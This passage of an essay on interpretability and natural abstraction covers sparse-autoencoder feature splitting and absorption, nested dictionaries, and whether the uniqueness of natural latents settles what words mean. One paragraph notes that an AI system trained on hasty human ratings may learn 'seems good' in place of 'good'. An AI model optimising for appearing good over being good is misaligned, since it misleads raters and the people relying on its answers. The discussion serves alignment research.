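The absence of a canonical dictionary is not a counterexample to the uniqueness theorem, because researchers train these dictionaries to reproduce a model's activity with few active features, not to satisfy mediation or redundancy. One could test a feature for "fir" by taking two separate passages about firs as the parts. The feature would satisfy redundancy if one could work out its value from either passage alone, and mediation if, once we know that value, the first passage gave no further help in predicting the second. The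 experiments on splitting don't include such a test. They show that the same network activity has useful descriptions at several levels of detail, but a feature at any of those levels might not be natural over any interesting parts.

### Features that miss their own examples

In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short". The general feature looks right on most inputs, so someone who inspects only the inputs that activate it may not notice the missing cases.

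The survey includes Chanin and colleagues' derivation of why this happens. Suppose 60% of inputs contain no tree, 30% contain a tree other than a fir, and 10% contain a fir. The network's activity is 0 in the first case, w1 in the second and w1 + w2 in the third, where w1 and w2 are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

Suppose 30% of inputs contain a tree that isn't a fir, and 10% contain a fir. One dictionary has an entry for w1, which means "tree", and an entry for w2, which means "what is special about firs". A fir activates both, so the average number of active features is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Another dictionary has entries for w1 and w1 + w2. A fir activates only the second entry, so the average falls to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Both dictionaries reproduce the activity exactly, so any penalty on active features favours the second dictionary, in which the "tree" feature is inactive on firs.

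In the second dictionary, the first feature really means "tree other than a fir", which English has no single word for. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

The two dictionaries nevertheless carry the same information, because we can work out which features are active in one from which are active in the other. The two pairs of features are therefore isomorphic. The uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer "tree" and "special to firs" over "other tree" and "fir", just as it gave no reason to record temperature and pressure separately instead of their sum and difference.

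Absorption is common. According to the survey, a comparison of many dictionaries found mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. Researchers measured these rates against classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the rates indicate how often features depart from categories that people had already chosen. They don't show that those categories are the network's own.

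### Dictionaries with several levels

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, a 2025 design named after Russian nesting dolls, keep several levels of detail in one dictionary. The first few entries form a small dictionary, which sits inside a larger one, and so on. Training requires each dictionary to reproduce the network's activity using only its own entries.

The fir example illustrates why this can discourage absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the first entry. If that entry responds to all trees, the small dictionary reproduces w1 for a fir but misses w2, for a squared error of 1. If the entry is inactive on firs, the small dictionary misses all of w1 + w2, and the error is 2. Since firs make up 10% of inputs, absorption now adds 0.1 to the average error and removes an average of 0.1 active features per input. It lowers the total loss only if the penalty for each active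 feature is greater than 1, whereas in an ordinary dictionary any penalty was enough. But researchers still choose how many dictionaries to nest and how large to make them, so they partly determine which levels of detail appear.

*C²R* (2026) instead attributes both splitting and absorption to objectives that assess each input separately and so don't require a feature to respond consistently to different examples of the same concept. It adds a penalty for inconsistency, which reportedly reduced both problems in experiments without making the reconstruction worse. This consistency requirement loosely resembles strong redundancy, but it applies to examples that the autoencoder has treated as related and doesn't include mediation.

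A tree of features may also be too restrictive. *Tree SAE* describes dictionaries that contain a feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle". If a dictionary held all three, "red triangle" would belong under both "red" and "triangle", which a tree doesn't allow. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes autoencoders that learn more general graphs of features.

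Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a general feature becomes cheaper than several specific ones. They use "absorption" for the case where a parent concept such as "fruit" and its children, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k children are active at once and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Using a feature for each child costs kλ, where λ is the penalty per active feature. Using only the parent costs λ plus an error of kα². The two costs are equal when

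λ = α² k/(k − 1)

With three children and α = 0.5, the boundary is at a penalty of λ = 0.375. The three specific features have a lower loss than the general feature at λ = 0.3 (0.9 against 1.05), but a higher one at λ = 0.5 (1.5 against 1.25). In Zhang and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the formula predicted the observed transition to within 15% in all 30 settings. In such data, a researcher can therefore move the dictionary from "apple", "banana" and "pear" to "fruit" by raising λ alone.

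## Whether choosing a level brings the ambiguity back

Like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, the parts and the error tolerance of a natural latent are settings that someone has to choose. Uniqueness was meant to remove the ambiguity that Quine described, but that ambiguity may only have moved from the latents to the choice of settings. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A natural latent is unique only relative to a division into parts and an error tolerance.
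2. A word doesn't come with a division or a tolerance.
3. Different divisions and tolerances can give latents that aren't isomorphic.
4. The choice between those latents affects what the word applies to.

It follows that uniqueness alone doesn't determine what a word names.

The first premise is hard to dispute because it only restates the conditions of the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell themselves leave speakers to find out which words go with which parts. If anything, the premise should also specify how much of the data an observer needs to identify the latent. For a dog, it is too strict to require that any single atom be enough, and too weak to require only that all the atoms but one be enough, since a dog is still recognizable after losing far more than one atom.

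Researchers developing the theory have looked for a condition in between, such as being able to recognize the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The simplest versions fail because small samples can reveal a variable that doesn't make the parts independent. For example, let s and r be random whole numbers from 0 to 100, and let part i, for i from 1 to 100, be the remainder when we divide s + ir by 101. Any two parts determine s, while one part alone gives no information about s. But s is not a mediator, because anyone who knows s can work out r from a single part, and then all the other parts.

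### Parts that are far apart

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, although their mathematics doesn't require it. Picturing them this way suggests a reply to the claim that words don't come with parts. People's eyes and hands are in particular places, so they encounter the world in local pieces whatever words they use. Defenders of the theory grant that the pieces can be larger or smaller, but they expect locality to settle most of what matters.

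Distance also limits what the parts can have in common. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), a post by one of the theory's authors, cites an earlier result, the Telephone Theorem. Under this theorem, information passing through many layers survives only if nearly every layer conserves it almost perfectly. Suppose 100 people pass on a yes-or-no message, and each repeats it correctly 99% of the time. The final version is right only about 57% of the time, little better than guessing. If each person is 99.99% accurate, it is right 99% of the time.

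Distant observers therefore have only a few well-conserved quantities to work with. *Natural Abstraction* (2022), which summarises the hypothesis that many kinds of mind will learn the same concepts, identifies these quantities with people's high-level concepts. The quantities can be hidden from view. For example, the DNA of a tree species is inside each tree, but trees many kilometres apart share it, and biologists had a concept of it long before they could read it.

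Locality partly explains which things people treat as objects. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* asks why a water bottle seems more like a thing than its left half does. As with the wooden chair, the bottle's position and orientation are approximately natural over its small pieces. By the persistence result, they are just as natural over the pieces of the left half, so the latent alone gives no reason to prefer the whole bottle. But the bottle is the largest set of pieces with this latent. If we add a piece of the table, redundancy fails, because the table's position doesn't reveal the bottle's.

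Locality helps less in choosing between "fir" and "tree". Suppose the firs T1 and T2 stand in the north of a wood and the acacias T3 and T4 in the south, with T1 and T3 on the western side. If we divide the wood into north and south, the natural latent is G, the 2 bits about trees in general. If we divide it into west and east, the latent is (G, S1, S2), which has 8 bits. Both divisions consist of connected pieces of land, and their latents differ because of where someone happened to plant the trees.

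### Parts that different people have seen

The parts could instead come from the speakers' experience, such as the dogs Carol has seen and the dogs Dan has seen. Each speaker must be able to work out a word's meaning from their own sample, so the most informative words they can share will name natural latents, wherever such latents exist.

This requirement rules out some plausible candidates. Two large samples of people will have nearly the same average height but may have very different average wealth, because a single billionaire can dominate the average. Average wealth may therefore not be redundant, even when the samples agree on how quickly large fortunes become rare.

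The result still depends on what each person has seen. If Carol and Dan have each seen one fir and one acacia, their shared latent has 8 bits. If Carol has seen only firs and Dan only acacias, their shared latent is G. Dividing the data by speaker gives at most one natural latent whatever they have seen, but they use both "fir" and "tree". To get both meanings, they must sometimes compare only the firs in their samples and sometimes compare species, and this choice of what to compare sets the level.

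Usefulness could guide that choice. The green lines in Alice's and Bob's pictures are a natural latent that hardly anyone needs a word for. But suppose many artists copied those lines and sold their pictures mainly to business owners, while programmers bought pictures with a different set of lines. People could then infer something about a stranger from the lines in a picture at the stranger's house, and they might well name those lines. One critic would go further and define concepts by what the information allows people to do. Treating a gear as one thing is useful because pushing one tooth turns the whole gear, which is also why people can learn so much about the rest of the gear from one part.

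These considerations explain why foresters need "fir" more often than most people do. But they depend on the speakers' purposes as well as on the theorem, so they support the conclusion that uniqueness isn't enough by itself. Locality and shared experience also don't fix a tolerance, so they leave open how finely "temperature" should divide the scale.

### A shelf of candidates

Against the claim that different divisions give different latents, Wentworth argues that many give the same one and that the remaining candidates are few and discrete. He compares the choice to taking books from a shelf that the environment has stocked, rather than picking any point on a continuum. People can change the options by changing the environment. For instance, if manufacturers built enough vehicles halfway between minivans and pickup trucks, the two clusters would merge. But nobody can merge them just by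 looking at the existing vehicles differently. Similarly, someone who wants a different law has to change what police and courts do.

The four trees are consistent with this, since 25 two-part divisions give only four latents. But the premise requires only two different latents, so the reply limits the ambiguity without refuting the premise. There are also few latents partly because the model has only two species.

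Suppose instead that there are s species, each with its own source and at least two trees. When we divide the trees into two parts, we can put each species on both sides or keep it on one. The latent contains G and the sources of all the species that appear on both sides, so there are 2^s possible latents, which is 1,024 for ten species and more than 10^30 for a hundred. No one has a word for most of them, such as the latent that combines what all trees have in common with the peculiarities of firs and elms.

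The candidates are discrete, but they are few only if we add a rule that excludes such combinations. Condensation provides one. It needs only s + 1 shared latents, one for each species and one for trees in general, from which we can assemble all the others. Only three labels include any particular fir, however many species there are.

One objection to the claim that many ways of looking at things agree is that we know to look at genomes, fur and bark only because we already understand what dogs are like, so we are now choosing among properties instead of objects. It's true that we can't count agreeing methods without first deciding which methods to count. But the agreement still has some value, because an observer who starts with any broad selection of an animal's properties will probably include several that single out dogs.

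### Three-legged grey dogs

A commenter on the theory raised a more radical version of the worry about the number of candidates. Any set of dogs, such as the grey ones with three legs, might have its own latent, which would contain what all dogs share plus whatever else the members of that set have in common. N dogs have 2^N subsets, so it takes N bits to specify one. If every subset were a possible meaning, there would no longer be a short list of candidates, and a word learned among 1,000 dogs would need 1,000 bits of evidence.

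Most subsets add no new candidate latent. Suppose the 1,000 dogs have a strong natural latent, so they share some general properties and are otherwise independent. By the persistence result, every subset of two or more dogs has the same latent, so these roughly 10^301 subsets supply only one candidate.

This result applies even to dogs that are all grey. Suppose each dog's coat colour is independent of the others', and five dogs in a group of ten turn out to be grey. A latent is a variable that must take the same value in every part, whatever that value is. The five grey dogs form 26 subsets of two or more, but colour is not a latent for any of them because the dogs only happened to match. If an observer deliberately selects grey dogs, they are sure to match, but their colour is then certain and contains no information.

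A subset has its own latent if its members share something the observer has yet to learn. Three-legged dogs may share a gait that an observer could learn from one and recognize in another. If so, they are like the firs among the trees, and "three-legged dog" is a candidate. If grey dogs also share an unknown gene, the grey three-legged dogs have a latent that combines the gait, the gene and what all dogs share.

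There can be many such combinations. Suppose 20 independent traits each divide the dogs in half, and the dogs on each side of every division have something else in common. When someone points at a first dog and names it, the word might require any subset of that dog's 20 traits, so there are 2^20, or about a million, possible categories. The commenter worried that no AI system could learn so many latents. It wouldn't have to, because it could learn one latent for each side of the 20 divisions and combine them as needed. But a word can still name a combination. "Ewe", for example, combines being a sheep with being female.

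The number of bits needed to choose a meaning varies greatly with what counts as a candidate:

| What the word could name | Number of candidates | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any subset of 1,000 dogs | 2^1000 | 1,000 |
| Any combination of one dog's 20 traits | 2^20 | 20 |
| One of k nested levels | k | log2 k |
| One of 7 nested levels | 7 | 2.8 |

Seven levels would be enough for the hierarchy that runs from an individual tree through living things to physical objects. Choosing one of the seven takes less than 3 bits of information, and under the size principle a few well-chosen examples can supply that much.

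Even with the 20 traits, a learner needs only a few examples. If "dog" requires none of them, each new dog will differ from the earlier ones in about half of the traits they all share. After the first dog and four more, only about 20/2^4 = 1.25 traits are still common to all five. This assumes that each trait is present in about half of dogs. If 99% of dogs have four legs, five examples will probably not rule out "four-legged dog", but a learner who takes "dog" to mean that will misjudge only one dog in a hundred.

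### Functions of a latent

A word might name a function of a latent rather than the latent itself, so a list of latents can leave out possible meanings. Every function of a natural latent is redundant over the same parts, but it is natural over them only if it contains the same information as the latent. A function with less information may still be natural over parts that record less detail, as "above 50 °C" was between the air and a fire alarm.

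If every function counted, there would again be an enormous number of them. An 8-bit latent with equally likely values has 256 possible values, so there are 2^256 yes-or-no functions of it, and choosing one takes 256 bits. Nearly all of these functions are arbitrary, such as one that gives "yes" for 131 values with no pattern. To make such a function natural, someone would have to build two devices that responded to it and to nothing else about the latent. We can exclude most functions by requiring that the parts record things that people or their instruments already detect.

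Some unwanted functions meet that requirement. One is "seems good but is actually bad", which a commenter raised earlier as a rival to "good". Two newspapers that independently expose frauds both detect it. People who rate an AI system's answers quickly may detect only whether each answer seems good. A system trained on their ratings could therefore learn "seems good" instead of the intended "good", which matches it on most answers but differs on the most important ones.

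The commenter suggested that training might still find the intended concept if the system already represents it much more strongly than the alternatives. This is a guess about how networks learn, and it goes beyond what the uniqueness theorem supports. They expected the problem to be easy for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for "human values".

### Observers at other scales

The replies so far have assumed that observers record roughly the same kinds of data. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations of reality. An organism's *Umwelt* is the world as that organism perceives it. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* also argues against convergence, claiming that abstractions depend on the observer. An observer can only summarize the properties its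 senses register, so one with different senses may need a different summary.

A recent critique ties the dependence to scale. It describes physics as a patchwork of theories, each accurate in its own range, with abrupt transitions between them. For example, the theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness where the rays focus. Real light forms a pattern of fine fringes there. The ray theory can't describe these fringes, and physicists can extract them from the wave theory only with special approximations. A learner who moved from one scale to another would therefore have to acquire new concepts, not just refine the old ones.

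According to the same critique, a simpler explanation for the apparent convergence of AI systems is that developers train them on text people wrote and photographs people took with cameras that record the light human eyes can see. A system trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or on astronomical data might settle on different concepts. Combining all these sources would broaden coverage, but each would still depend on human instruments and human decisions about what to record.

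This is a strong reason to doubt that one division is correct for every observer, but it doesn't weaken the theorem, whose mathematics the critique accepts. The theorem still guarantees translation between any two observers who meet its conditions, even if one of them thinks in terms of molecules. It doesn't guarantee translation if they observe different parts.

As the zeroth law illustrated, redundancy lets temperature be a different function for each body, as long as the results agree. This answers one of the critique's arguments against temperature being a natural latent across all systems, which is that no single microscopic property is the temperature in both a gas of molecules and a gas of photons.

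A reader answered the critique by informally describing experiments that trained networks on things that occur close together in time. A network that could memorize its training texts reached 97% accuracy but learned nothing that transferred to new ones. When the collection was too large to memorize, its accuracy was only about 43%, but it formed categories that also applied to unseen novels. The reader also reported that the same signal carried over between text and gene activity, which shared human writing can't easily explain. If these results hold up, convergence depends partly on how much a learner has to compress its data, which means it depends on something like the tolerance as well as the observer's scale.

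Scale adds little ambiguity to most human words. Carol and Dan have similar eyes and are about the same size, and neither perceives a forest as a collection of molecules. Even according to the critique, convergence may be strong among systems trained on human data. Its warning applies mainly to AI systems that learn from very different data, and to people who assume such systems will still share their concepts.

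### How much looseness speakers accept

Another response is that several latents do fit a word, but this doesn't matter. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* requires only that words point to internal representations that approximately match across the people communicating. Carol and Dan may never have had exactly the same concept of a tree, yet they talk about trees without trouble. On this view, the theory shouldn't have to be more precise than people require each other to be.

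How well this works depends on how often the candidates classify things differently. Suppose a wood has 10 firs and 90 acacias. If Carol calls all of them trees and Dan calls only the firs trees, they disagree about 90 of the 100 plants and would misunderstand each other in most conversations about the wood. If they disagree only about whether one stunted acacia counts, they can easily tolerate the difference.

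Where only firs grow, Carol and Dan would agree about every plant and might never discover that they meant different things. Their agreement would end when one of them saw an acacia, much as Newton's "mass" caused no trouble until physicists studied fast-moving bodies. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* also gives a reason to care about such hidden differences. An agent benefits from concepts that keep working as it learns more, and a concept that only happens to match other people's in familiar cases may not keep working.

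Speakers can therefore tolerate many small differences, but not the difference between "fir" and "tree". For words like these, all four premises are true, so the conclusion follows.

### Re-description, levels and boundaries

The remaining ambiguity differs from the one Quine described. He was concerned with arbitrary re-description, in which someone replaces a model's internal variables with different ones and keeps all its predictions. When the parts are fixed and the tolerance is small enough, natural latents are unique apart from changes of notation, so they can't be arbitrarily replaced in this way.

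The uniqueness theorem applies equally to discrete levels such as "fir" and "tree", since each is unique over its own parts, so we can't use it to choose between them. But it does make the choice easier, because once we have specified the divisions worth considering, each contributes at most one candidate. A parent who points at an acacia can then rule out "fir" without also having to rule out endless variants of "tree".

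Vague boundaries are a separate problem that remains after speakers agree on a level. Whether a plant is a tree can be a latent over the plant's features, such as its height, trunk and genome. Suppose that for 98 plants in 100 every feature gives the same clear answer, while for the other two each feature shows only that the plant is a borderline case, with both answers equally likely. The average uncertainty is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits, so the latent passes a tolerance of 0.05 bits. But anyone looking at a borderline plant still has a full bit of uncertainty about whether it is a tree. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 bits would disqualify the latent without settling the answer for either plant.
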